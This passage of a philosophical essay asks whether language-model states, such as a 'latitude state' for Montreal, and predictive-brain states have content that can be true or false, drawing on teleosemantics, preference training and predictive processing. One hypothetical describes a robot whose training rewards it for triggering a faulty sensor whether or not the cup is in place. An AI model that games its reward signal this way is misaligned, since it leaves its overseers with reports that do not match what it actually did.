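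Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a state needs referential grounding, which means that it must carry information about something in the world and that selection must have given it the function of doing so. The latitude state meets the first condition indirectly, through text written by people who have travelled, measured and looked at maps. Even the order of words can reflect events, as in "veni, vidi, vici", which lists Caesar's actions in the order they happened. They point out that people rely on indirect connections too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it. They regard a language model as one more link in the chain by which people pass on information.

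Williams sees a significant problem here, because words often occur without the things they refer to. We talk about absent, past and imaginary coconuts, so the word "coconut" is a poor sign that a coconut is nearby. This matters less for latitude, because a text can carry information about where Montreal is even if its writer is somewhere else. If surveyors discovered that the city was at 52 degrees, many texts would eventually change.

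The first condition can't determine what the state is about, because the state also carries information about texts and beliefs. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that informational relations are abundant, so their case depends mostly on the second condition.

### What does prediction select for?

To apply the second condition, Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish a model's proximate function from its ultimate functions. Its proximate function is to predict the next token, and its success at this depends only on the text. Its ultimate functions are what it is supposed to achieve by predicting tokens, such as describing places accurately.

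Teleosemanticists disagree about whether ultimate functions can fix content. Papineau based the content of the frog's state on the most immediate thing that the prey-catching system is supposed to achieve. Under that rule, a text predictor's states are about whatever ensures that it gets the next token right, which seems to be a fact about texts.

Mallory, in *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings*, reaches a conclusion of this kind about embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Mallory analyses one algorithm for producing them. An earlier version of the work, which Umeå University's *Teleosemantics for neural word embeddings* summarises, used Word2Vec, a simple system from 2013. One form of Word2Vec takes a word w and predicts which words c will appear near it:

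p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Σ exp(u_k · v_w)

Here v_w is the embedding of w, and u_c is a second vector that the system keeps for c. The dot multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds the results, and the sum runs over every word k in the vocabulary. If "snow" scores 2 with "Montreal" and "palm" scores 0, the system assigns "snow" about 7.4 times the probability it assigns "palm" of appearing nearby. Training adjusts the vectors until these probabilities fit the texts.

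Mallory uses a consumer-based theory like Millikan's. In Word2Vec, the natural consumer of a word's embedding is the step that turns it into predictions. For the embedding of "Montreal", that step works well only if "Montreal" appears near the predicted words, so the embedding describes the contexts in which the word appears. Mallory classes embeddings as "pushmi-pullyu" representations, Millikan's term for signals that both describe and direct. A beaver's splash, for example, signals danger and directs other beavers to dive.

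Mallory also argues that changes between embeddings correspond to changes in what they represent. In an example from a related system, subtracting the vector for "man" from that for "king" and adding that for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If embeddings represent contexts, this calculation reflects a change in the words that typically appear nearby, and only indirectly a change from one kind of monarch to another.

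This is a convincing account of Word2Vec, where each embedding has essentially one job. In a transformer, the consumers of a state are often other layers with more specialised jobs. Mallory, in *Representation in LLMs*, emphasises that transformers can also use relations between vectors that some earlier designs couldn't, through attention, which compares the vectors for different parts of a text. So the latitude state in a transformer need not have the same kind of content as an embedding in Word2Vec.

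*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, nevertheless reaches a similar conclusion about language models. It argues that they have serious difficulty meeting the requirement of a suitable selection history, and that the states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, meaning how often words appear together. Montreal's location, for example, affects pretraining only through the texts. If Montreal had been somewhere else but every text had stayed the same, training would have produced the same latitude state, whereas different texts might have produced a different one even with Montreal where it is.

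Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that pretraining can still select for states about the world, though they are more tentative about this than about later training. There are far more ways to describe the world than there are facts to describe, so it is more efficient to recover the facts than to memorise the descriptions. For example, people mention the distances between cities when they write about flights, road trips and wars. A thousand cities have 499,500 distances between them, but a model can calculate them all from 2,000 numbers, a latitude and a longitude for each city. Training should therefore favour states that track location. Coelho Mollo and Millière's main evidence is the Othello network, and they expect the argument to work only in limited domains, because most text does not follow rules as strict as a board game's.

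Geography is a promising domain for finding states about the world, since distances between cities obey the laws of geometry. But efficiency favours any compact map that fits the texts, whether or not it is accurate. If people's mistakes are scattered, the best map will be close to the true one, with a few exceptions stored separately. If their mistakes are systematic, for example if they imagine all cold cities too far north, a map of where people think cities are might be just as compact and fit the texts better.

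Coelho Mollo and Millière add that a pretrained model can pick up a new task from examples in its prompt. The prompt might pair several colour words with the numbers that produce those colours on a screen, then ask for the numbers for "cyan". Success depends on a fact about colour. They suggest that the model in effect optimises for this new standard of success as it processes the prompt, which would favour activations that help it succeed. But this is selection only in a loose sense, because the model's weights don't change and the activations last only as long as the task.

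Williams takes a position between these two. A model that has only been pretrained has the task of producing probable text, whether or not it is true. But it might do this by using internal states that match the real world. To write dialogue for a character who is bad at geography, for example, it might start from the true locations and distort them. Or it might rely directly on which words tend to appear with which city names. Both methods serve the same task, so we have to find out which one the model uses.

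### What do raters reward?

Coelho Mollo and Millière's stronger argument concerns post-training. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods. A method called direct preference optimization then changes the model's weights to reduce

L = −log σ(β[r(a) − r(b)]), where r(y) = log(p(y) / p₀(y))

The judges preferred answer a to answer b. p(y) is the probability the model now gives any answer y, and p₀(y) is the probability it gave y before this training. σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model must keep to its earlier behaviour. L falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable and the rejected one less probable.

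This training can favour a true answer over a fluent, probable one. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that it selects internal states because they carry information about the world that helps the model give true answers. This selection gives the states the function of carrying that information, even if they sometimes fail to do so. On this account, the latitude state is about Montreal even though it is wrong.

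*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that post-training still trains a model to predict tokens, so any implicit beliefs it has are about correlations between tokens. This seems accurate for the part of post-training in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. It fits preference training less well, because the training objective there depends on which whole answer judges chose, and they may choose the less predictable one.

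*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* raises a harder objection. It accepts that post-training changes what a model's states represent, but argues that this training redirects them towards human beliefs, which people express in texts and in their ratings of the model's answers. The formula for L makes this plausible, because latitude doesn't appear in it and can affect training only through which answer the judges prefer.

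Suppose the judges say from memory which city is farther north in each of 100 pairs, and get 95 right. A model that follows the true latitudes gives the answer they prefer 95 times, while a model that follows their beliefs gives it 100 times. Training therefore rewards the belief when it differs from the fact, so if the judges wrongly think Montreal is north of Paris, the model is rewarded for agreeing.

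Coelho Mollo and Millière could compare the judges to a measuring instrument. A factory might adjust its new thermometers until they agree with a reference thermometer. If the reference reads half a degree too high, the new ones will too. We would still say the new thermometers are wrong about the temperature rather than right about the reference. But we say this partly because people make and buy thermometers to measure temperature. The same reasoning would make the latitude state wrong about Montreal only if we also consider what developers or judges were trying to achieve, not just which answers they rewarded. Coelho Mollo and Millière's example includes such an aim, since the judges are trying to pick the more truthful answer.

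Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects that this makes the model's connection to the world depend on human raters. Teleosemantics earned its credibility by explaining animals that have no language and were shaped by selection for tasks such as feeding and fleeing. Cojocariu thinks it loses its explanatory power when applied to systems selected for producing adequate language. Their causal relation to the world is "inherited ancestry", and they lack the close contact that animals have with their surroundings. On this view, the model's error about Montreal seems to repeat the raters' error. A commenter on Coelho Mollo and Millière's post is similarly worried about people judging success, since engineers also tune simple industrial controllers until they behave well.

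Relying on others doesn't seem to prevent internal states from being about the world. A sheepdog owes some of its abilities to its breeders, and people rely on others for their thoughts about uranium. But a dog that can't see sheep will fail to herd them, whatever its breeders believe, whereas a model that shares its raters' mistake about Montreal isn't penalised for it during training. Relying on humans is therefore most troublesome when the raters alone decide what counts as success.

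The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod has objected to the post-training argument on different grounds. As quoted by Coelho Mollo and Millière, he finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" would determine whether a model's states have meaning, because pretraining makes language models so impressive and post-training only adapts them to particular tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple organisms have states with content, and a complex system might produce impressive outputs without any. Post-training could therefore add little to a model's abilities but still introduce truth as a standard.

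This answers Grindrod's objection, but it leaves open whether post-training selected particular states for what they track. The latitude state probably formed during pretraining, and post-training may hardly have changed it. Coelho Mollo and Millière say that useful states persist through post-training because of the information they carry. For this to count as selection, a state's survival should depend on whether it helps. Researchers could test this by training one copy of the model on questions where location matters and another on questions where it doesn't. If the latitude state survived equally well in both, it would be hard to argue that post-training had selected it for tracking location.

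### Public words and present uses

Grindrod's own approach begins with the meanings of public words rather than the contents of mental states. He applies Millikan's and Gareth Evans's theories of linguistic meaning. Evans distinguished people who know the bearer of a name from those who learn the name from others. Someone who has only heard of Montreal can still use its name to refer to the city, because they join a community's existing practice of using the name. A language model might join the practice in a similar way.

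Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) also draw on a philosophical tradition which holds that a word refers to something because of the word's history, even if the person using it has never experienced that thing. The words in a model's training data have such histories, which may be enough for the model's own words to refer.

On these approaches, the sentence "Montreal is further north than Paris" is about two cities and is false, which is plausible. But the approaches don't determine what the latitude state is about. Similarly, a parrot's words might have a history in English without any state in its brain representing what they refer to.

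*Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes a theory of internal states based on how people use a model. A model has what the paper calls a deployment function if people design, deploy or use it to do something. Its components get their own functions from how they contribute to that deployment function, even if nobody knows how they work. The paper compares them to minerals in Roman marine concrete, which form tiny plates that resist fractures. The plates served the Romans' purpose of building in seawater, even though the Romans didn't know about them.

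If a company uses the model to write travel guides, the latitude state is supposed to track where cities are, so it is wrong about Montreal. If a psychologist uses the model to study popular misconceptions, the same state may be supposed to track what people believe, so it is right. The paper argues that tying content to use in this way suits researchers who look inside models, because they usually want to explain how well a model performs the tasks people use it for now, whatever its training rewarded. This view also means that a model whose weights arose by chance could have states with content once someone used it.

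The disadvantage is that if the company and the psychologist used the same model on the same day, the state would have two contents at once, or its content would change with each user. This is acceptable if the aim is to explain a tool's performance, but less attractive if we want to know what the model's states are about independently of anyone's purposes.

In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant treats language models as models in the scientific sense. On this view, a language model as a whole represents a class of appropriate texts that its makers have defined, and doesn't directly represent the world. This claim concerns what people can use the model to study, so it leaves open what the latitude state is about.

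### Where the verdicts part

| Account | What the latitude state is about | Is its value for Montreal a mistake? |
|---|---|---|
| Mallory, if the analysis of embeddings extends to it | The contexts in which the city's name appears | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after pretraining | Co-occurrence statistics | No |
| *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, after post-training | Human beliefs | No |
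| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after pretraining | Possibly the city's location | Yes, if so |
| Coelho Mollo and Millière, after training for accuracy | The city's location | Yes |
| Williams | Whatever match explains the model's success | Depends on the match |
| Cojocariu | No connection to the city except through people | Only as a copy of the raters' mistake |
| *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* | Whatever its present use requires | In a travel guide, yes |

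The answers in the last column apply to a state that exactly matches the texts and the raters' beliefs. If the state's value for Montreal were 60, that could count as a mistake on every account that gives the state content, but the accounts would differ on what the mistake was about.

The answer may matter less than it seems. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* argues that, at least where understanding is concerned, a system can deal competently with the world without having states that are directed at it. For example, a model that represents only people's beliefs about cities can still give good directions if those beliefs are mostly true.

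The true content might also be something that isn't in the table. In their 2026 post, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that training could give language models contents that don't match human concepts. The latitude state might track some mixture of latitude, climate and how remote a place sounds in writing, because this mixture helps predict text. We would then be wrong to call its value for Montreal a latitude of 52 degrees, even if a probe could usually recover the right latitude from the state.

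### Evidence from cases where text and fact differ

Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków and that hardly anyone hears about it. A model that still names Warsaw is wrong about the capital, but right about how people are likely to complete a sentence about it. Its behaviour is the same under either description, so we have to know what its task is to decide whether it has failed. Williams identifies the task by what training rewarded.

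Williams proposes an intervention to test whether a model succeeds because its states match the world or because they match word statistics. In ordinary text, "Australia" probably appears with "Sydney" more often than with its capital, "Canberra", and "Nigeria" with "Lagos" more often than with its capital, "Abuja". Researchers could adjust a model's activations to fit the real capitals better, then separately adjust them to fit these word statistics better. The adjustment that improves performance more indicates which match explains the model's success. Performance is measured by how accurately the model predicts text if it is pretrained, or by how many true answers it gives if it is trained to be truthful.

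Existing experiments come close to this. Williams describes a vector that Merullo and colleagues found, which a model adds when it turns a country's name into its capital's. Adding the same vector elsewhere could turn "China" into "Beijing", though it had no effect in 37% of cases. The model therefore uses a systematic relation, but it could be between countries and capitals or between two classes of words. In another study, Chen and colleagues pushed the activations for cities away from values that matched the cities' true coordinates, and two models became worse at naming the country each city was in. As Williams notes, the researchers judged the answers by the facts, although the models had learned only to predict text. They also didn't test whether disturbing the match with word statistics would do more damage.

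We could test the latitude state by changing its value for Montreal from 52 to 45.5 and seeing which predictions improve. Tables of sunset times depend on where a city really is, while casual remarks about the far north depend more on popular belief. If the model then predicted the tables better and the remarks worse, this would be good evidence that it uses the state as a latitude. But someone could still argue that the state is about the content of well-informed texts. For a model trained only to predict text, no experiment can completely separate a city from the best texts about it, because the city affects the model's score only through texts.

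To study preference training, researchers could instead compare two copies of the model, one trained on answers judges gave from memory and the other on answers calculated from satellite measurements, using cities where the two disagree. They could check whether the latitude state moved towards popular belief in the first copy and towards the true latitude in the second. This would show what each kind of training selects for, but it would not fully settle the dispute about the first copy. Coelho Mollo and Millière could say that its judges were aiming at the truth, and their critics could reply that training rewarded only what the judges believed.

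### Training on what happens

Training on outcomes can remove human opinion from the process. For instance, developers can reward a model when a program it has written produces the right result. The model still only reads and writes text, but a program that doesn't work will fail the test even if every rater thinks it looks correct. Training can therefore select states because they help the model track what the program does, rather than what people believe about it.

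Adding a camera or a body to a language model is not enough to make its states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that CLIP was trained to match images with captions, which gives little reason to think that its states have the function of tracking anything beyond the images and captions. They make a similar point about SayCan, in which a language model breaks instructions into steps and a separate system moves a robot. Whether the robot succeeded or failed never changed the language model, so having a body gave its states no new functions.

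Other systems are trained to act. RT-2 and OpenVLA learned to turn images and instructions into movements, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's post mentions Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series as more recent examples. If a state helps a robot pick up a cup because it tracks where the cup is, training can give it the function of tracking the cup's position. This is closer to how a rat's place cells get their content. But such training would not give the latitude state the function of tracking latitude unless it also included tasks that depend on where cities are, such as planning a flight to Montreal.

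Even then, the robot's reward may depend on a sensor meant to detect whether the cup has reached the shelf. If the sensor is faulty, training will reward the robot for triggering it, whether or not the cup is there. This raises the question of whether the robot's states are about the cup or the sensor, just as a model's states might be about the city or the raters' beliefs about it. A frog's nourishment doesn't depend on a sensor reading in this way, because the frog must actually catch food to get it. The closest equivalent for a robot would be a process that keeps or discards its control system according to where the cups actually end up.

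## Can prediction error itself supply the standard of correctness?

Suppose a robot reaches for a cup and predicts that its fingers will touch something after 10 centimetres. If they touch nothing, the robot has evidence that it was wrong about the cup, without needing a rater or reward. Some philosophers think that this kind of self-correction can play much of the role that teleosemantics gives to selection. On their view, a system's states can be right or wrong because of how it predicts its input and responds when those predictions fail, whatever its past.

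The letter network doesn't correct itself in this way. A separate program calculated its errors and adjusted its weights, and after training, nothing revises the network when a prediction fails. The proposal is meant for systems that calculate their own errors and change in response, and the main example is the brain.

### A brain that predicts its own input

According to predictive processing, the brain runs a layered generative model, which is a model that can simulate its own sensory input. Each layer predicts the activity of the layer below it, and the lowest layer predicts the signals from the senses. The mismatch between predicted and actual activity is the prediction error. Each layer revises its estimates to remove as much of the error as it can, and passes the rest upwards. Lower layers deal with fast changes, such as the next sound of a barking dog, and higher layers with slow ones,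 such as the times of day when its owner walks it.

How far an estimate moves depends on how reliable the input is. In the simplest case, where all the uncertainty follows bell curves, the best new estimate is

m′ = m + (πₗ / (πₚ + πₗ)) (e − m)

Here m is the old estimate, e is the input and e − m is the prediction error. The precisions of the old estimate and the input are πₚ and πₗ, and a higher precision means less spread. If the robot expects the cup at 10 centimetres, its camera indicates 16, and the camera is twice as precise as the expectation, the new estimate is 14.

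A system can also reduce the error by acting. If it predicts that its hand is at the cup, it can move the hand until the prediction comes true. Defenders of the theory call this "active inference", and they call revising the estimate "perceptual inference". Neuroscientists have not settled whether the brain implements the theory as its defenders propose, so the philosophical claims about it are conditional on the answer.

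### A map of causes

Gładziejewski (2015), in *Predictive coding and representationalism*, asks whether the generative model represents anything, or whether "representation" is just a convenient word for whatever comes between stimulus and response. He compares the model to a street map. A map shares structure with its territory, guides its user's actions, can do this when the territory is out of sight, and lets the user discover mistakes by getting lost. Gładziejewski argues that a generative model has all four features, and that a structure with only some of them, such as a key that has to match its lock to work, may represent nothing.

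The structure that the model shares with the world is causal and probabilistic. Suppose an animal's model has a variable for tigers. The variable should make stripes and roars as probable as real tigers make them. It should also affect the model's other variables over time in the way that tigers affect other things, such as people. And if live tigers are more common than plush ones in that animal's environment, the model should assign a higher probability to a live tiger before any evidence arrives.

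Someone who takes a tiger for a plush toy and tries to hug it will get a large prediction error. The person's model may not distinguish tigers from toys, or the model may be good but misapplied in bad light. Gładziejewski compares the first error to using an outdated map and the second to mistaking your location on an accurate one. In both cases, the brain can't compare its model with the world directly, so it has to rely on the prediction error that its actions produce.

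On Gładziejewski's definition, a system misrepresents when the hypothesis it selects doesn't match the actual cause of its input, and acting on that hypothesis therefore tends to do a poor job of reducing prediction error in the long run. Prediction error is only a "fallible sign" of misrepresentation, not what makes the state false. An action can fail even though the system represented the world correctly, if the system miscalculated the mismatch. A false hypothesis can also work well for a while, as when someone walks past a sleeping tiger thinking it is a toy.

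This account also needs a standard of success for actions. Gładziejewski holds that the purpose of reducing error is to keep the organism in the states it expects to be in, such as being fed and uninjured, and accepts that the account somewhat resembles teleosemantics. The resemblance may be closer than he accepts, because the size of the error doesn't determine which states the organism should expect. If an animal's model happened to predict constant injury, its errors could stay small while a tiger ate it. To count this as failure, we need a reason why the model should predict health. Natural selection would provide one, and so perhaps would the fact that an animal whose model predicts otherwise soon dies.

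### Misrepresentation in bits

Kiefer and Hohwy (2017), in *Content and misrepresentation in hierarchical generative models*, offer an exact measure of misrepresentation that compares the probabilities a system arrives at with those an ideal update of its own model would give.

Suppose someone indoors hears pattering on the window. Their model gives rain a probability of 0.2 before the sound. It gives pattering a probability of 0.8 if it is raining and 0.2 if it is not, because the neighbours have a sprinkler. The probability of rain with pattering is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the probability of pattering without rain is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The ideal update, by Bayes' rule, therefore gives rain a probability of 0.5. If the person's brain jumps to 0.9 instead, the Kullback–Leibler divergence is

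KL(q‖p) = 0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits

where q stands for the system's probabilities and p for the ideal ones.

A brain can rarely calculate the ideal update directly, because it would have to add up the probabilities of every combination of causes that could have produced the input. But it can approach the ideal without knowing it, by reducing a quantity called free energy:

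F = Σ q(h) log₂ [q(h) / p(e, h)] = KL(q‖p) − log₂ p(e)

Here h is a hypothesis, e is the evidence, and p(e, h) is the probability the model gives to both together. When q is 0.9 for rain, F is 2.17 bits. The last term, −log₂ 0.32, is 1.64 bits and doesn't depend on q. So any change in q that lowers F lowers the divergence by the same amount, and F reaches its minimum of 1.64 bits when q is 0.5. Since the first expression for F uses only the system's own probabilities, Kiefer and Hohwy say the animal can use this measure in learning.

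They call this internal misrepresentation and distinguish it from a mismatch between the model and the facts. Suppose the sprinkler runs so often that rain causes only 10% of patterings. A brain that updates ideally and settles on 0.5 has no internal misrepresentation, but its model diverges from the true probabilities by 0.74 bits. If rain instead caused 90% of patterings, the brain that jumped to 0.9 would have the right probability but still have 0.53 bits of internal misrepresentation.

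Kiefer and Hohwy expect the two measures to converge over time, because the world shapes the input from which the model learns. They see it as an advantage that no teacher has to label the examples, since this avoids a regress of teachers like the one that arose for the instrument maker's dial.

Kiefer and Hohwy also apply the measure to the disjunction problem. Suppose a system has a single hypothesis, *dog-or-sheep*, instead of one for each animal, and that local dogs weigh about 20 kilograms and local sheep about 80. If the system expects the weights to follow a single bell curve, it will expect animals of about 50 kilograms, which it will hardly ever meet. In the long run, it will make more errors than it would with separate categories. Kiefer and Hohwy conclude that applying the combined category always involves some misrepresentation, even of a dog, and that there is no deep difference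 between being ignorant of a distinction and getting it wrong. The extra error explains why a learner should replace the category. It is less clear that the error makes the category *false* of a dog, since the animal is either a dog or a sheep.

### Errors that never arrive

Prediction error compares a prediction with input, so a system can be wrong about the world without producing any prediction error. In the letter process, suppose the hidden state is B but the first two letters are both misprinted as A. An ideal observer gives the second A a probability of about 0.67, so it causes only 0.57 bits of surprise. If the next letter is a correct B, it causes about 3 bits, so the accurate letter produces a larger error than the misleading one. The internal measure doesn't reveal the mistake either, because the observer updated ideally throughout and its divergence was zero.

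A defender can reply that the large error pushes the observer back towards the truth, and that a good model is right on average. Kiefer and Hohwy accept that even very probable hypotheses are sometimes false. But further input will never correct a model that predicts the input perfectly and gets its causes wrong. Kiefer and Hohwy admit that two very different networks of causes could produce the same input, so they reject an older measure, by Geoffrey Hinton and Terrence Sejnowski, that compared only predicted and actual input. They consider the chance of this happening in real cases negligible. That seems optimistic, because infinitely many hidden mechanisms could produce the letter stream, and networks can predict the motion of the same planets by fitting ellipses or by calculating forces.

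A prediction error also doesn't determine whether the prediction or the world should change. If the robot predicts that its hand is at the cup and the hand is 6 centimetres away, the error is the same whether the prediction was a report of where the hand is or an instruction to move it. The mismatch makes the prediction wrong only if it was a report, since an instruction isn't wrong just because it hasn't been carried out yet.

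### What are the probabilities about?

The calculation of 0.53 bits used two numbers for the hypothesis we called "rain" and two for its alternative. The divergence would have been the same if we had called the first hypothesis "hail" or "sprinkler" throughout. *What are the contents of representations in predictive processing?* separates the mathematical contents of the brain's states from their cognitive contents. In the example, the mathematical content is a probability distribution over two values, and the cognitive content is that it is probably raining. The divergence concerns the probability distribution and presupposes that the distribution is about rain.

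Kirchhoff and Robertson, in *Enactivism and predictive processing*, press a similar objection. They argue that the divergence measures information and amounts to covariance, and that facts about covariance do not entail facts about content. The backwards dial illustrates this, since mutual information is itself a divergence and did not distinguish that dial from the ordinary one.

This objection refutes the idea that the divergence *creates* content, but Kiefer and Hohwy don't rely on it. They say a prediction can be in error only if it already has a content that could be true or false. On their account, the rain hypothesis gets its content from its place in the whole model, including what it predicts and what makes it more or less probable. The model gets its content because its structure resembles a possible environment and the system exploits the resemblance. This is a kind of functional-role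 theory, on which a state's meaning depends on its relations to the system's other states. They contrast it with teleosemantics, and it would seem to give a duplicate of the brain the same contents whatever its history.

The theory then has to explain which environment the model is supposed to match. Kiefer and Hohwy note that if a model were only about the imaginary world that fits it exactly, it could never be wrong. They say that error requires an independent target. In perception the target is the actual environment, but when someone is reading a story it could be a fictional one. A model that predicts rain on a dry day is wrong if the system is perceiving the weather, but not if it is daydreaming. The model's structure can be identical in both cases, so the target has to come from how the system uses the model.

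*Predictive processing and anti-representationalism* (Facchin 2021) makes a more radical criticism. It argues that no structure in a predictive processing system meets the conditions that defenders of these views accept for being a representational vehicle. If that is right, the system has no representations whose content a theory could explain.

### Content from future learning

Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, looks for the standard of correctness in what a system is likely to learn. Theories such as Dretske's look instead to what a state indicated when the system learned to use it. Buckner argues that these theories face a dilemma. If the state had to correlate perfectly with its content during learning, then learners never make mistakes while learning, but they plainly do. If a looser correlation is enough, the problem of the frog's detector returns.

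On Buckner's theory, a representation is about whatever property it would most likely come to indicate better if the system revised it in response to its errors. This assumes that the error correction works properly and that the system stays in its present environment. Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger for the first time at a zoo and called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so her mistake wasn't a lapse from past accuracy. But children in her position reliably learn the difference, so on this theory her state already meant *cat* and was false of the tiger.

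Buckner argues that the child can avoid circularity by checking simpler expectations, which doesn't require her to know already what her state means. Someone who takes a decoy for a duck expects quacking and feathers. When these fail to appear, the person may start to give more weight to quacking and less to shape. Nobody has to know in advance where these revisions will lead. Bad revisions tend not to last because they cause more errors.

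Buckner illustrates the process with Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers's model of the hippocampus, a network that learns to predict its next input through a middle layer with fewer units than the input. Because the network can't memorise everything, it has to merge patterns that lead to the same results and separate those that lead to different ones. William James described this kind of separation in 1890, reporting that claret and Burgundy tasted almost the same until practice in naming them made the small differences seem large. Buckner expects the stable groupings in simple animals to match natural kinds in most cases.

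On this theory, frogs that go on snapping at pellets however often they get nothing to eat lack this sort of content, though they may still have simpler contents that come from evolution. The theory also suggests experiments. For years, researchers disagreed about whether apes and ravens represent what others *see* or only where others' eyes point. Bugnyar, Reber and Buckner taught ravens to look through a peephole to find and steal food that a person had hidden. Later the ravens hid their own food beside an open peephole while a loudspeaker played the sounds of another raven next door. They guarded the food as they did when another raven was visibly watching, although there were no eyes to follow. Buckner concludes that they represented seeing all along, though not all sceptics agree. The result is good evidence that the ravens' state was not tied to gaze, but weaker evidence that future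 learning fixes content, because a theorist who thinks the past fixes content could also say that the state was useful because it tracked what competitors see.

The theory faces a difficulty because different environments would lead to different revisions. If the language model with the latitude state continued to train on casual remarks about cold cities, its prediction errors might keep Montreal at 52 degrees, but training on tables of sunset times would push the value towards the true one. The state's current meaning would therefore depend on which texts count as the model's environment. A child's environment is less open to choice, since she can hardly avoid meeting real cats.

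The theory still relies partly on history. It applies only to error correction that is "properly functioning", and a brain disease that made someone's concepts drift would not change what those concepts had meant. We need some standard for distinguishing learning from such drift, and past selection is a natural candidate. The simpler expectations about quacking and feathers must also have content, which Buckner traces to evolution, development and basic forms of learning, so history still helps determine content at this lower level.

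### The function of an error signal

The philosophers Ross Pain and Stephen Mann argue that the signals in a predictive brain get their content from function. They apply Millikan's theory to neighbouring layers. When a higher layer sends a prediction down, it is the producer and the lower layer is the consumer. When an error signal goes up, the roles reverse. Each layer has the function of reducing prediction error in the long run, because brains whose layers did so guided action better.

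Their example is a rat that has learned to press a lever for food. A prediction of how the pressed lever will feel goes down through the layers, and the rat moves until it feels what was predicted. On their account, the prediction describes the lever as pressed, which is false at first, and also directs the rat to press it. Like the beaver's splash, it is both a report and an instruction, and this gives one answer to the puzzle about the robot's hand.

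The error signal has a different kind of content, which is that the prediction was wrong by a certain amount. Pain and Mann adapt this idea from Shea's argument about reward signals in the brain. If an error signal is about whether a prediction was accurate, the prediction must already have accuracy conditions, so the error signal cannot supply the standard of correctness. Pain and Mann accept this. On their account, error signals keep the model accurate, while its content comes from its structural resemblance to the world, perhaps starting with a rough structure that the animal inherits.

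They therefore use two theories of content for one system, structural resemblance for the models and teleosemantics for the signals between them. They defend this by pointing to scientific practice. In one experiment, monkeys judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and got a drink if they were right. They could instead choose a safe option that always gave them about 80% as much to drink, and they chose it more often when the motion was harder to judge. To explain this, we need internal states that stand for rewards, and teleosemantics suits these states because learning selects them for their results. A map in the hippocampus may need a different explanation.

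Using two theories is reasonable if each explains something the other doesn't, but they could give conflicting answers about the same brain. A layer's structure might best match the shape of the lever while the signals it sends have the function of getting food. Pain and Mann also treat reducing prediction error and representing the world accurately as one function described in two ways, since a layer that does one will do the other. This raises the frog problem again, because the layer's function could concern the lever or only the sensations the lever causes. Learning favoured the layer because the rat got food, which supports the view that its function concerns the lever, but that argument relies on feeding rather than prediction error.

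### Does free energy give a theory of meaning?

Some researchers use free energy for much more than measuring how far a brain is from an ideal update. According to the free-energy principle, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed, a self-organising system that keeps itself in a steady state away from equilibrium "looks as if" it minimises free energy (*An active inference approach to semiotics*). A mammal, for example, keeps its body much warmer than most rooms and would usually die if it cooled to room temperature. We can describe it as expecting to be warm and acting to make that expectation true.

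Ramstead, Friston and Hipolito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, argue that the principle can provide a formal theory of how internal states get their content. The mathematics pairs a system's internal states with probabilities for what lies outside it, and they propose to use this pairing to assign content to those states. They concentrate on views that do not treat representations as straightforwardly real. On one of these, the contents that matter in explanation are mathematical rather than cognitive. On another, representations are fictions scientists find useful.

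The relabelling objection applies to the mathematical contents. Pairing internal states with probability distributions doesn't determine whether a distribution is about rain, or whether it would be false on a dry day. If the contents are useful fictions, the scientist's description can be right or wrong, but the principle leaves open whether the organism's own states can be.

The words "as if" matter here too. Friston's *The Physics of 'As If'* applies them to our own brains, which may look as if they are making simplifying approximations when they are only minimising complexity. This is close to Demski's structural sense of "optimised", and it has a similar drawback. A candle flame also keeps its shape away from equilibrium for a while by burning fuel. If the principle applies to flames, we can describe a flame as expecting a supply of wax and air, but few people would say it is mistaken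 when a draught blows it out.

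## Is optimisation pressure enough, or does meaning need something more?

Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin think we should resist saying that a frog is mistaken when it snaps at a pellet, though many people would say so. They accept that natural selection shaped the frog's visual system to guide its snapping, and that some snaps are failures, but they deny that this history gives any of the frog's internal states content that could be true or false.

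### Guiding a response and describing a thing

Hutto and Myin think that the frog's states guide its tongue without describing anything, much as a handrail guides people down a staircase without describing it. As Mann and Pain explain, Hutto and Myin accept that these states are directed at flies, and call this directedness "Ur-intentionality". But they argue that a state has content only if its function is to represent that "things stand thus and so", and that selection never gives a state this function. They call the difficulty of explaining content in natural terms the hard problem of content. On their view, only creatures that take part in social practices, such as making claims to one another, have states with content.

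Hutto and Myin's main reason for denying that selection gives states content comes from Jerry Fodor. An explanation in terms of selection stays true when we redescribe the things it mentions. If frogs' detectors spread because they helped frogs catch flies, and flies are the most common insects in the pond, then the detectors spread because they helped frogs catch the most common insects in the pond. But a report of a belief can become false when we redescribe what the belief is about. Someone can believe that there is a fly in the soup without believing that the most common insect in the pond is in the soup. Philosophers call this sensitivity to description intensionality, with an "s". Hutto and Myin conclude that selection can't determine how the frog's state describes its target, and so can't give it content.

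I think this argument combines two kinds of case. In the first, two descriptions always apply together but pick out different properties, and selection can sometimes distinguish between these, as it does between a heart's pumping and its thumping. In the second, the descriptions are two names for one thing. No causal process could distinguish Mark Twain from Samuel Clemens, because they were the same man. The argument is strongest for the second kind.

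Mann and Pain reply that Hutto and Myin have merged the requirement that a state can be true or false with the requirement that its content be fine-grained enough to distinguish between ways of thinking about the same thing. Mann and Pain argue that teleosemantics meets the first requirement but doesn't need to meet the second.

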